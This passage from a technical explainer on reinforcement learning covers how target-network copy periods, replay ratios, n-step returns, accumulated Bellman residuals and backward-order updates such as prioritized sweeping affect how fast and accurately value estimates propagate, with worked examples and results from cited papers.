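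In the opposite case, a refit turns an error of 1 into −1.5. Training with long copy periods then diverges, because each refit multiplies the error by −1.5. A single update that goes 40% of the way to the refit leaves an error of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, so it reaches the exact solution.

Lee proved the general version. If the refitted value iteration passes a stability test, learning converges to the exact solution for all sufficiently long copy periods and all sufficiently small positive values of τ. If ordinary Q-learning passes the test, learning converges with a period of one. Neither condition determines what happens for the periods in between. In the first example, where the overshoot alternates in direction, learning converges with a period of 2, diverges with 3, and converges with every period from 4 onwards.

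With soft updates, setting τ = 1 gives ordinary Q-learning only if the program updates the target network after the online network. If it updates the target network first, the target at τ = 1 is always one update old, and the stability of ordinary Q-learning no longer guarantees convergence for τ near 1.

Lee's test is based on the worst sequence of policies that the maximum in the target could produce, so failing it does not prove that a particular run diverges. The main analysis also leaves out sampling noise, and its conditions are hard to verify for a real problem. Still, the analysis shows that a target network does more than reduce the step size, because it changes which errors feed back into the targets.

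The results are similar with noise. *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) compared ordinary TD learning with three versions that keep a separate target, again with linear features and a fixed policy. In their simulations, the versions with a separate target started more slowly but ended with smaller errors and less variance. The corridor example predicts the slower start, and the improvement at the end comes from targets that fluctuate less.

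### How long to wait between copies

If long periods give accurate backups and short ones give many backups, the best period should change during training. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, worked this out for a table. They treat the copies as an outer loop of value iteration and the updates between copies as an inner loop that computes each sweep inexactly. If E_n is the largest error at copy n, and η_n is the error with which the inner loop approximates the backup, then on average

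E_{n+1} ≤ γE_n + η_n

Early in training, E_n is large, and even an inaccurate backup reduces the error because the contraction by γ outweighs η_n. Near the solution, the contraction removes very little error, so the error stops falling unless η_n is small. In the inner loop, the step size starts at 1 after each copy and then shrinks like 1/k, so η_n falls in proportion to 1/√K_n, where K_n is the number of updates in period n.

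The remaining problem is how many updates K_j to give each period j. An error made in one period shrinks by a factor of γ in each later period, so after N periods the error from period j has weight γ^(N−1−j). The total number of updates needed for a given final error is smallest when K_j is proportional to this weight to the power 2/3, so the optimal period length grows like γ^(−2j/3). With γ = 0.99, each period is 0.67% longer than the one before, and the length doubles about every 100 periods. The formal theorem has (1 + γ)/2 in place of γ, which halves the growth rate, but Weissmann and colleagues' algorithm, Increasing-Cycle Q-Learning, uses γ itself.

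The theorems compare sample complexities for an expected error of ε. Let ξ be the smallest probability with which any state-action pair comes up in an update. When γ is close to 1, the best constant period needs about

log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²)

transitions, and growing periods need about

1 / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²)

If all periods between target-network copies have the same length, the number of copies needed grows linearly with the effective horizon, up to a logarithmic factor, and the length of each period grows as the horizon's fourth power. A longer horizon therefore increases the number of steps needed to average out noise in each period much more than it increases the number of backups.

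Making the periods between target updates grow removes only the logarithmic factor from the bound. Weissmann and colleagues show that no other schedule would improve their error bound by more than a constant factor, but they don't show this for the actual error. The theorems also don't show that a target network reduces the amount of data needed. Li and colleagues' bound for Q-learning without a target network is lower, with the fourth power of the horizon and 1/ξ instead of 1/ξ², though the difference may come from the proofs rather than the algorithms.

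The experiments show larger differences than the logarithm suggests. One set uses a 4 × 4 grid with 52 state-action pairs. The agent must get from one corner to the opposite corner past three bombs and a region where the rewards are either −2.1 or 2.0. This region is slightly worse on average than the rest of the grid, but a few lucky draws make it look better. Each update picks a state-action pair uniformly at random, and the results cover 50 random seeds.

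| γ | Copy every 1,000 updates | Every 10,000 | Every 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | stalls at a large error | stalls at a large error | error falls to around 0.1 |
| 0.95 | large error throughout | stalls at a large error | small error, high score |

With γ = 0.7, short constant periods made fast progress and then stalled, long ones were slow, and growing periods were fast and didn't stall. With γ = 0.9, growing periods reached the lowest errors. With γ = 0.95, growing periods worked well when they started at 10,000 or 100,000 updates, but could still end with a substantial error when they started at 1,000. This is probably because the period grows by only 3.5% per copy at that discount, so it takes about 135 copies and 2.8 million updates to get from 1,000 to 100,000.

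The distance from the goal to the start had almost no effect on these results, since the best path takes seven steps and seven accurate backups would be enough to carry the reward back. The short periods failed because each backup averaged too few noisy rewards, about 19 per state-action pair with a period of 1,000. Weissmann and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary Q-learning here to heavy early overestimation caused by a large constant step size.

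In the other set of experiments, Weissmann and colleagues trained a DQN on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. With very short periods between target-network updates, training sometimes failed entirely. With medium periods, the agent learned quickly and then levelled off, and with long ones it learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the periods during training made it much more stable when they started short, and did no harm when they started long. To stay close to the theory, the experiments used plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimizer, Adam, and lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 within every period. It is an open question whether growing periods also help with Adam and in larger games.

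They also outline a version that needs no schedule. The program averages the TD errors for each state-action pair since the last copy, and makes the next copy once these averages are close enough to zero. On the grid, this shortened periods that were longer than necessary and converged better than a fixed period of a million updates. With a network, it would be harder to tell when a backup is accurate, because the averages are easy to keep only in a table.

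### More updates for every step

An agent whose experience is hard to collect, such as a robot, can replay its stored transitions more often. The replay ratio, the number of updates per environment step, is 1/4 for DQN and Rainbow and 1 for soft actor-critic and MR.Q.

How much a higher replay ratio speeds up the spread of reward information depends on whether the copy period is counted in environment steps or in updates. Suppose the agent in the 1,000-square corridor makes one update per step and copies every 10,000 steps, so that the reach moves 0.63 squares per period. With ten updates per step and a copy still every 10,000 steps, the reach moves almost 1 square per period, a gain of 58% for ten times the computation. If the agent instead copies every 10,000 updates, it makes ten copies in the same time and the reach moves 6.3 squares. Soft target updates happen after every learning update,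 so with them the ceiling per environment step rises in proportion to the replay ratio.

In practice, high replay ratios often make networks worse. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents overfit their earliest experience and then learn poorly from later experience. To fix this, they periodically reset part or all of the network and keep the replay buffer. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, used resets to raise the ratio up to 128 for soft actor-critic.

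After a full reset, the values have to spread back from the reward again, so the ceiling depends on the number of updates between resets. For example, with τ = 0.005 and a reset every 40,000 updates, the values can spread back at most 200 steps, however long the run is. That is enough for γ = 0.99 but not for γ = 0.999.

### Learning several backups at once

While the online network in DQN learns one backup, it can't start on the next. *Iterated Q-Network* (Vincent, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) removes this wait by training a chain of networks at the same time, each serving as the target for the next. The first learns one backup of a frozen starting network, the second learns a backup of the first, and so on. Periodically, the whole chain moves forward by one network.

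With a chain of five networks, each backup trains for five periods instead of one. A developer can use the extra training to make backups more accurate or to make each period a fifth as long, which would raise the speed ceiling fivefold. Reward information still has to pass between networks through replayed transitions, so in the table version of the corridor it can't travel along the chain faster than α/N states per update, the speed without any target network. The chain therefore helps most when C is far above N/α. In a deep network, the chain adds moderate computation and memory, because its members can share most of their layers.

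### Doing without a target network

The remaining option is to compute the targets from the online network and prevent divergence in some other way. Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues (2024) did this for soft actor-critic in *CrossQ* with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using their average and spread over a minibatch. They passed current and next states through the network together so that both get the same rescaling. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, also dropped the replay buffer. Their agent collects fresh transitions from many copies of the environment in parallel and relies on layer normalization, a similar rescaling, for stability.

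Without a frozen copy, reward information is no longer limited to one backup per copying period, and its speed depends only on replay or fresh experience. In the corridor, removing the copy would make little difference if it had been updated every 1,000 updates, but would increase the speed tenfold if it had been updated every 100,000. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton had already suggested in 2019 that methods such as Tree Backup might benefit greatly from having no target network if learning stays stable, but they did not test this.

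In 2025, Vincent and colleagues proposed a compromise that freezes only the last layer of the network and computes the targets with the current version of all the other layers. They also add a chain of such last layers to learn several backups in parallel. Each last layer is so small that a long chain uses hardly any extra memory.

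## Errors that build up along the chain of backups

Unlike a table, which can store the result of a backup exactly, a neural network only approximates it, because it has a limited number of weights, shares them among all states and trains for a limited time. The next backup uses that approximation in its target, so the estimate one step further back contains the earlier error plus a new one. Reward information can therefore reach a state a thousand steps away and still leave its value estimate badly wrong.

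### The value error is a sum of residuals

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy along a path with no randomness and no discounting, from s_0 to the end at s_H. Let Q_t be the estimate for the move it makes at step t, and r_t the reward for that move. The Bellman residual is the gap between the estimate and its one-step target:

e_t = Q_t − r_t − Q_{t+1}

The value error, ε_t, is the gap between Q_t and the true value. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so r_t equals the true value at step t minus the true value at step t + 1. Substituting this for r_t gives e_t = ε_t − ε_{t+1}, or

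ε_t = e_t + ε_{t+1}

The error at each step is the error at the next step plus one residual. After the last move there is nothing left to estimate, so the error there is zero. Working back from the end,

ε_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{H−1}

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that this is exact for any critic (a learned value function that helps train a separate policy) at any point in training. With a discount γ, the residual k steps ahead has weight γ^k.

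The corridor of 101 squares shows that a residual can be zero where the value is wrong. After 50 sweeps of value iteration from zero with γ = 1, only the square at d = 51 has a nonzero residual, which is −1. Every square behind it has a value error of −1 and a residual of zero. The TD loss, which is the mean square of the residuals, is 1/101, or about 0.01, although half the squares still have their initial value of zero.

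### How fast the sum grows

To estimate the sum, Xu and colleagues treat the residuals as random noise. They assume that each has an average of zero, that all have the same variance however long the path is, and that residuals at different steps are at most weakly correlated. Random errors partly cancel, so H of them add up to about √H times the size of one. The typical error at the start is then

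√(H × TD loss)

With a TD loss of 0.01, a typical residual is 0.1. Over 4,096 steps the error at the start is about √40.96, or 6.4.

How serious an error of 6.4 is depends on the rewards. If every step gives a reward of −1, the start has a value of −4,096 and the error is 0.16% of that. If the only reward is 1 at the end, the error is more than six times as large as the value. A loss of 0.01 is therefore very good in the first task but too high to be useful in the second.

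The error can be larger than the formula gives. If all the residuals have the same sign, nothing cancels, and 4,096 residuals of 0.1 add up to 410. This happens in an example from Xu and colleagues, where every reward is negative and the network pulls its estimates slightly towards zero, so each estimate is a little too high. If neighbouring residuals tend to have opposite signs, the sum can grow more slowly than √H. In a table that has converged, all the residuals are zero, so no error accumulates. In the half-trained corridor the formula gives √(101 × 1/101) = 1, which is the correct error, but that error comes from a reward that hasn't arrived yet.

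Discounting limits how large the error can grow, because distant residuals count for less. For uncorrelated residuals, the typical error can't exceed the typical residual divided by √(1 − γ²). With a loss of 0.01, the limit is 0.7 for γ = 0.99 and 2.2 for γ = 0.999. Song, Park and Lee (2026) found the same limit differently in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, by adding fresh random noise to every sweep and calculating where the error settles.

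### A lock with up to 4,096 digits

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, built a combination-lock task to measure this accumulation directly. It has between 256 and 4,096 states in a line. Each state has one correct action, which moves the agent forward, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted. The order of the states and the correct actions are chosen at random, so the agent has to memorize them all.

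The two learners were DQN with one-step targets and DQN with 64-step returns. In the longest lock, the one-step learner had to chain 4,096 backups and the 64-step learner 64. Both used a network with three layers of 512 units and trained for 5 million updates on data that covered every state and action evenly.

As the lock got longer, the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN. The two had similar TD errors, but one-step DQN's Q-values were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the goal. Enlarging the network, lowering the learning rate or slowing the target network's updates improved one-step DQN little or not at all, while 64-step DQN did much better with the default network.

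Two details of the set-up favour the 64-step learner. First, the data consist of runs of 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones, so the 64-step return for a wrong first action also counts the 63 wrong actions that follow. At the start of the lock, this widens the gap between the two actions from 1 to 64, which makes the choice easier without changing the value of the correct action. Second, Park and colleagues averaged the success rate over all evaluations during training. Their soft target updates, with τ = 0.005, allow at most one backup per 200 updates, so values needed at least 819,000 updates to reach the start of the longest lock. The average for one-step DQN therefore includes the first 16% of the run, when it had almost no chance of opening that lock. Neither detail explains the large errors in the Q-values of correct actions at the end of training.

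### Robots with a billion transitions

Park and colleagues then asked whether more data could solve the problem in harder tasks. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed dataset without acting during training. In simulation, a robot arm had to move eight cubes to given positions or solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. The data came from scripted robots that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked around at random, and the datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion transitions. The learners received exact positions instead of camera images, which removed the difficulty of interpreting images.

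None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions:

- Flow behavioural cloning imitates the data and learns no values.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns one-step values using only actions that occur in the data.
- SAC+BC is soft actor-critic with a penalty for straying from the data. It also learns one-step values.
- Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns which states tend to follow which others, without bootstrapping.

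All four methods scored zero on the task with eight cubes. They generally improved with more data on the two-cube task and on a 16-button puzzle. The same scripts collected the data for all three tasks, so poor coverage is unlikely to explain the zero scores.

The table gives success rates, in percent, with a billion transitions. The maze figures are from 1 million updates into training, and the others are averages over the last evaluations, near 5 million updates. In the n-step column, only the critic's targets change, to 50-step returns for the cubes and the maze and 25-step returns for the puzzles.

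| Task | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, n-step | CRL | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |
| 20-button puzzle | 16 | 71 | 19 | 5 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle | 16 | 36 | 12 | 4 | 71 |
| Giant maze | 5 | 82 | 62 | 19 | 48 |

In the puzzles, one-step SAC+BC succeeded on only one of the five test goals. Longer returns raised its scores on three of the four tasks with no change to the network. In the maze, CRL did far better than one-step SAC+BC, though CRL's results varied widely between runs. The gap fits the idea that bootstrapping was the problem there.

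Long chains of backups can't explain the cube results. SAC+BC also scored zero with 50-step returns, while hierarchical imitation, which learns no values, reached 27%. The hierarchical method uses one network to choose a subgoal some steps ahead and another to choose actions that lead there. Park and colleagues argue that the best next action towards a distant goal can be too complicated for a single network to learn, even if the values are perfect.

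SHARSA, their own method, combines the two ideas. It proposes subgoals by imitation and picks the one with the highest value according to a critic trained on n-step returns. On the cubes, it reached 36% with 100 million transitions and also did worse with a billion.

Park and colleagues tried nine other changes to one-step SAC+BC. The largest network had 591 million parameters, about 35 times as many as the default, and took eight days to train. It helped on some tasks but was still far from solving the cube task. Transformers, a more flexible policy, ten critics instead of two, and lower learning and target-update rates made little difference overall. Weight decay, larger batches and five times as much training helped on the maze task but not on the other three.

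### Too few updates or too much error?

Park and colleagues acknowledge that one-step DQN might still solve long locks with a much larger network and a very low learning rate. They claim that it "scales poorly", meaning that the compute and tuning it needs may become impractical.

The measured errors alone don't show that errors build up along the chain of backups, because an unfinished run can look the same. In a lock where every step gives a reward of −1, a run that has made 1,000 backups gives every state more than 1,000 steps from the goal an estimate of about −1,000. The target network's estimates fall slowly, and the online network can match them closely throughout, so the TD loss can stay small while the estimates are thousands too high. These errors also grow with distance from the goal.

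The length of the run is more informative, because five million updates allow 1,220 updates per backup in the longest lock. The target network's delay uses about 200 of those updates. Each batch of 512 covers a sixteenth of the 8,192 state-action pairs, so the remaining updates visit each pair about 60 times per backup. That should be enough for the values to reach the start unless the network learns very slowly, so accumulated error is the more likely explanation.

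Xu and colleagues trained on a modified lock for only 1 million updates, or 244 per backup at length 4,096. If they used the batch size and target network from their robot experiments, each pair was visited fewer than three times per backup. The error of one-step TD grew about a thousandfold between lengths 512 and 4,096. The square-root formula predicts growth by a factor of 2.8, and residuals of constant size and equal sign would give a factor of 8. The residuals must therefore have grown a great deal as well, plausibly because training was unfinished.

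Too few updates also seem to explain part of the one-step method's poor result on the maze. With 10 million transitions, one-step SAC+BC rose from 4% after 1 million updates to 25% at the end of training, while the n-step version went from 80% to 82%. On the puzzles and cubes, even 25 million updates didn't help much.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) reports a different failure in one-step critics trained on the same maze. All rewards there are −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive, but in 14 of 15 runs the average estimate grew beyond 900. More updates might not fix this, because an overestimate raises the targets for earlier states, whose estimates then rise too.

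Whether limited compute makes a system short-sighted depends on the source of the error. An unfinished run leaves out distant rewards, but error accumulated along the chain of backups can make them look either too small or too large.

### Similar states share values

With a billion transitions and 5 million updates of 1,024 samples each, the program draws each transition about five times. In a table with a separate entry for each transition and a step size of 0.1, a reward would move back by about half a step in the whole run. Any one-step method that learns from this much data does so because updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

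Generalization can carry value further than one step per backup. An agent that has learned the values of the last squares of one corridor will assign value to the last squares of another that looks the same, before it has collected any reward there. If the two corridors work alike, the assigned values are correct and save the agent many backups.

Merging neighbouring squares doesn't make the reach advance faster on average. Suppose the network gives all ten squares in each block of the corridor the same estimate. In each sweep, nine squares have targets from their own block and one has a target from the next block, so with γ = 1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the next block's. The first trace of the reward travels ten squares per sweep, but the reach still advances by only one square per sweep on average.

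A network that treats very different states as alike spreads value to the wrong places. Suppose the squares at d = 2 and d = 60 in the corridor look identical and share one estimate, with γ = 0.99. Their true values are 0.99 and 0.55. The square at d = 60 has some value after two sweeps, so the entrance gets its first value on sweep 43 instead of 101. But the shared estimate settles at 0.69, and the backups pass this error on to almost the whole corridor. The estimates from d = 3 to d = 59 end up 31% too low, and those from d = 60 to the entrance end up 24% too high.

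A network can gain little from generalizing between states in the combination lock. Each state's input is a short binary code, and the order of the states is random, so states with similar codes aren't necessarily at similar distances from the goal. The robot tasks have more structure for a network to use, so values probably travel faster in them than the lock results suggest.

### Shorter chains and their biases

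With n-step returns, a state d steps from a reward needs only d/n chained backups, so fewer residuals add up. But the return also includes the actions that the data happened to contain, and some of them were bad. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects for the squared error at the start:

error² ≈ (H/n) × loss + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

A is the average amount by which the recorded actions fall short of the policy the critic is meant to evaluate. With H = 4,096, a loss of 0.01 and A = 0.001, going from one-step to 64-step backups lowers the error from 6.4 to 4.1, but with A = 0.01 the same change raises it to 40. The shortfalls all have the same sign, so they don't cancel.

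On their lock, replacing 0.2% of the later actions in each 64-step window with wrong ones sharply increased the error of 64-step TD, even though 88% of the windows contained no wrong actions. The 64-step targets estimate values for an agent that makes a wrong move about once every 500 moves and goes back to the start each time. Such an agent would need more than a million moves on average to open a lock of 4,096 states.

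Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic's value for that action is at least as high as its value for the best of several actions generated by a model of the data. Otherwise, the target bootstraps there. In the lock, this gated method had lower error than one-step and 64-step TD at every length. Its average success rate on six groups of robot tasks was 74%, compared with 49% for 8-step TD, the best of the three plain TD methods they tested.

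The gate hardly shortens the chain. About 77% of the targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six, so a reward 1,000 steps away still needs at least 700 chained backups. The shorter chain therefore can't explain most of the gain, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the choice of which targets to extend. The gate also adds its own source of error, because it relies on the critic's ranking of actions, which may be wrong.

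Another way to shorten the chain is to have the critic score a sequence of h actions as a single decision. The critic then bootstraps once every h steps, and the recorded actions cause no bias because it evaluates the whole sequence. But its values are for an agent that carries out each sequence without reacting to what happens on the way, so they can be too low where reacting would help.

Song and colleagues use such a chunked critic only to guide an ordinary one-step critic. They add a penalty, with weight β, that pulls the one-step critic towards the chunked one, more strongly when the chunked estimate is higher. The one-step chain keeps its full length, but each backup passes on less of the error. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 instead of 0.99, and the noise term in their bound on the squared error falls from 50 to 4.3 times the noise variance. However, the one-step critic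 also takes on up to 83% of the chunked critic's squared error, plus a term for the interaction of the two. In a small gridworld with artificial noise, the combination had smaller errors than either critic alone.

SHARSA uses longer steps at two levels. Its critic evaluates subgoals 25 or 50 steps ahead, which cuts a chain of 1,000 backups to 40 or 20, and its subgoal network saves the policy from having to plan the whole route. The critic estimates how well the behaviour in the data, rather than the best policy, would do from a subgoal. Park and colleagues note that the method also assumes the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal within each short segment. They say it mitigates the accumulation of error but does not solve it.

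Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step chain and add checks between the estimates of distant states. On average, acting optimally from the start is at least as good as following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. Whenever the estimates violate this rule, a penalty raises the earlier estimate or lowers the later one. A single update can therefore raise an estimate based on evidence from up to 64 steps ahead, but such evidence can lower it only through ordinary one-step backups.

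In the giant maze, this method succeeded in 76% of attempts, one-step TD in none, and n-step TD in 38% with n = 4 and 6% with n = 64. The penalties added about 5% to the training time. The penalties are biased when the environment is random, because the program compares estimates with a single outcome, and a lucky outcome can push an estimate too high. To test the effect of this bias, Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions. Their method did at least as well as one-step TD at every noise level they tried.

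## Updating states in backward order

A learner can also spread reward information faster by changing the order of its backups, without shortening the chain. If the agent stores a walk through the corridor and makes the same updates backward from the reward, every target contains an estimate that the agent has just updated.

### What reversing the order saves

With α = 1, a single backward pass of 101 updates gives every square its true value, while forward passes need 10,201 updates.

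With a smaller step size, the fraction of its true value that a square at distance d has after k backward passes follows

f_k(d) = (1 − α) f_{k−1}(d) + α f_k(d − 1)

The only change from the forward equation is that the last term comes from the current pass instead of the previous one. With α = 0.5 and estimates that start at zero, the fractions are:

| Backward pass | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
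|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.227 |

With backward updates, some reward information reaches every square on the first pass. The half-way mark moves back one square per pass, twice as fast as with forward passes.

The coin game needs one new rule. In the forward version, every toss uses up a pass. In the backward version, a pass continues as long as the coin comes up heads, because a square that has just been reached can pass the information on immediately, and only tails ends the pass. So f_k(d) is the chance of getting d heads before the k-th tail, which equals the chance of at least d heads in k + d − 1 tosses:

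V_k(d) = γ^(d−1) · Pr[Binomial(k + d − 1, α) ≥ d]

The forward formula has k where the backward formula has k + d − 1, so after k backward passes a square has exactly the value it would have after k + d − 1 forward passes. Reversing the order saves d − 1 passes, whatever the step size.

On average, d(1 − α)/α tails come up before the d-th head, so a square has half its value after about that many backward passes, compared with d/α forward ones. For d = 100:

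| Step size α | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 9,900 |

Updating states in backward order saves a share of passes roughly equal to the step size α. It is therefore very effective in a deterministic environment, where the agent can use α = 1, and nearly useless in a noisy one that requires a small α. At small step sizes, longer targets such as λ-returns help much more.

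Random order is faster than forward order but slower than backward order. Suppose each pass updates every square once in a freshly shuffled order, with α = 1. Reward information moves back at least m squares in a pass if the next m squares come up in backward order, which has probability 1/m!. The average advance is 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … ≈ 1.72 squares per pass, so covering d = 100 squares takes about 58 passes.

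No order speeds up learning in the looping square, because its target contains its own estimate. *Topological Experience Replay* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that the backward sweep is the best order if the agent can never return to a state. With loops, no order can update every state after all of its successors, but Hong and colleagues also cite experiments in which backward sweeps still helped.

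### Prioritized sweeping

An agent in a noisy environment can still make full backups if it averages out the noise in a model of the environment. The model estimates transition probabilities from how often each action led to each next state. Moore and Atkeson (1993), in *Prioritized Sweeping*, combined such a model with a rule for choosing which state to back up next. Peng and Williams independently developed a very similar method in *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework* (1993).

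An earlier, shorter paper by Moore and Atkeson, *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the algorithm. After each real transition, the program does the following:

1. It updates the counts for the state that the agent has just left and puts this state at the top of a queue.
2. It takes the top state off the queue, backs it up using the model, and notes the size of the change, Δ.
3. It looks up the state's predecessors, which are all the states from which the agent has ever moved there. Each predecessor gets a priority of Δ times the estimated probability of that move, unless it already has a higher one.
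4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty or it has made a preset number of backups.

Many implementations also leave a predecessor out of the queue if its priority is below a small threshold.

On the first walk through the corridor, no estimate changes until the last move. The last square's estimate then rises from 0 to 1, which puts the square before it in the queue with priority 1. That square's estimate rises to 0.99, which queues the square before it, and so on. If the program is allowed 101 backups after this move, every square has its exact value at the end of the first walk. In a much longer corridor, with γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, the program would stop about 460 squares from the reward, where the reward is worth about 1% of its full value.

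TD(0) cannot update states in backward order because its table of values doesn't record which states lead to which. A program that does this needs at least a list of each state's predecessors. In a random environment, it also needs the transition probabilities to estimate how much a change in one state's value affects another's. For 10,000 states, a full table of these probabilities would have 100 million entries, but Moore and Atkeson store only the transitions that the agent has experienced.

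The first test of prioritized sweeping was to estimate the probability of ending in a white final state instead of a black one in a random network of 500 states. After 100,000 observations, its average error was 0.024, the same as that of a method that solved all the equations again after every observation. When each method instead had 300 seconds of computing time, the error was 0.021 for prioritized sweeping and 0.079 for TD learning. The method that solved all the equations again had an error of 0.23 because it had processed only about 1,000 observations in that time.

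The control tasks mainly compared prioritized sweeping with Dyna, Sutton's method of making extra backups from a learned model, for randomly chosen states, after every real step. In a maze with 4,528 states, both methods made ten backups per step and explored in the same optimistic way. Dyna needed 245,000 observations before 98% of its decisions were optimal, and prioritized sweeping needed 59,000. When the maze randomly changed half of the agent's moves, Dyna needed 310,000 and prioritized sweeping needed 200,000. The advantage probably shrank because the agent needed more observations to estimate the probabilities, and a better order of backups can't reduce that need.

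Another task, with up to 15,000 states, was to find the shortest path for a rod that could move and rotate among obstacles. With 100 backups per step, Dyna needed 55,000 observations and 1,500 seconds, while prioritized sweeping needed 14,000 observations and 330 seconds. When the limit was raised to 2,000 backups, Dyna needed only 21,000 observations, but its computing time nearly doubled. Prioritized sweeping still needed 13,500 observations, so 100 well-chosen backups per step had been nearly as effective as 2,000.

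A full backup takes longer the more successors a state has. *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (2013) describes a later variant in which each backup uses the current value of only one successor, so the time it takes doesn't depend on how many there are.

### Replaying whole episodes backward

A deep Q-network has no list of predecessors, but its replay buffer stores episodes in the order they happened. Long-Ji Lin, who introduced experience replay in the early 1990s, replayed episodes from end to start. Lee, Choi and Chung (2018) illustrate the benefit in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*, using four states in a row and one stored episode of five moves, including a step back. With α = 1, five backward updates find the best path, while updates in random order need more than 40 draws to find it with near certainty.

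Reversing the updates alone achieves little with a target network, which allows at most one backup per copy in any order. Lee and colleagues get around this by computing the targets themselves in backward order. The program draws a whole episode and gives the last move its reward as the target. For each earlier move, it takes the frozen network's estimates for the next state and replaces the one for the action that the agent actually took next:

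new estimate = β × (target of the next move) + (1 − β) × (frozen estimate)

The target for the earlier move is its reward plus γ times the largest of the estimates. The program then trains the network on all these targets. The diffusion factor β is between 0 and 1, and when β = 0 the method uses ordinary one-step targets.

In the corridor, the resulting targets equal λ-returns with λ = β, so the reward can move back an average of 1/(1 − β) steps with each copy of the target network, or two steps for β = 0.5. The two methods differ if the stored episode contains a bad move, because a λ-return includes the bad result, while backward targets can use the higher estimate of another action instead.

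The maximum also makes the method prone to overestimation. Successive screens in a video game look almost the same, so the network gives them similar values, and an estimate that is too high raises the target for the move before it, then for the move before that, and so on. The diffusion factor limits this effect, because an error k moves ahead enters the target with a weight of at most β^k. On Atari games, β = 1 produced values far above the scores the agent achieved, and β = 0.5 mostly avoided this. In small mazes whose states looked quite different, β = 1 worked best.

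In those mazes, Lee and colleagues measured the ratio of the agent's path length to the shortest possible length after 100,000 training steps. With walls on half of the squares, the median ratio was 2.3 for backward updates, 3.1 for returns over the whole episode and 16.6 for one-step DQN. With few walls, whole-episode returns did slightly better than backward updates. By 200,000 steps, the median agent of every method took the shortest path.

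The table gives their results on 49 Atari games, where 0% is the score of random play and 100% that of a human player.

| Method | Frames | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 million | 134% | 40% |
| Prioritized replay | 10 million | 157% | 41% |
| Backward updates, β = 0.5 | 10 million | 254% | 52% |
| Backward updates, adaptive β | 20 million | 348% | 92.5% |
| DQN | 200 million | 241% | 93.5% |

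Lee and colleagues conclude that their method matches DQN's mean with 5% of the data and its median with 10%. The median is more informative because the mean depends heavily on a few games with very high scores. With 10 million frames, the median improved only from 40% to 52%. The adaptive version, which nearly matched DQN's median, trains eleven networks with different values of β on the same data and regularly copies the best one. It needs less experience but more computation.

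The target network may explain part of the gain. If the program copies the network every 10,000 updates, as in the original DQN, it makes 62 copies in a run of 10 million frames. One-step targets can then carry a reward back at most 62 steps, which is less than the effective horizon of 100. With β = 0.5, the limit is about 125 steps.

Lee and colleagues also proved two convergence theorems for the tabular version. In a deterministic environment, backward updates converge to the optimal values for any β between 0 and 1, under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration. In a random environment, their proof requires β to be small enough. One condition is that β be at most the action gap divided by how far a lucky outcome of the worse action exceeds that action's average. For example, if a safe action always pays 1 and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, the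 risky action averages 0.5. The gap is then 0.5 and a win exceeds the average by 9.5, so β must be at most about 0.05. With β that small, the targets are nearly one-step targets. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and neither theorem gives a convergence rate.

Rotinov (2019), in *Reverse Experience Replay*, dropped the target network instead. Each minibatch contains transitions 300 steps apart in the buffer, and the next minibatch starts slightly further back, so the updates move backward through several stretches of experience at once. The spacing keeps each minibatch from filling with nearly identical neighbouring states. Training a network in reverse order alone was unstable, so Rotinov drew about half of each minibatch at random.

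The method was competitive with DQN and Double DQN on mountain car, averaged over three runs. On the Atari game Breakout, with a buffer a tenth of the usual size, it was steadier than the standard method and scored higher on average. The evidence that the backward order helped is weak, because the Breakout baseline used a target network copied every 10,000 updates and Rotinov's agent had none. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of removing the target network.

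### Choosing transitions by their errors

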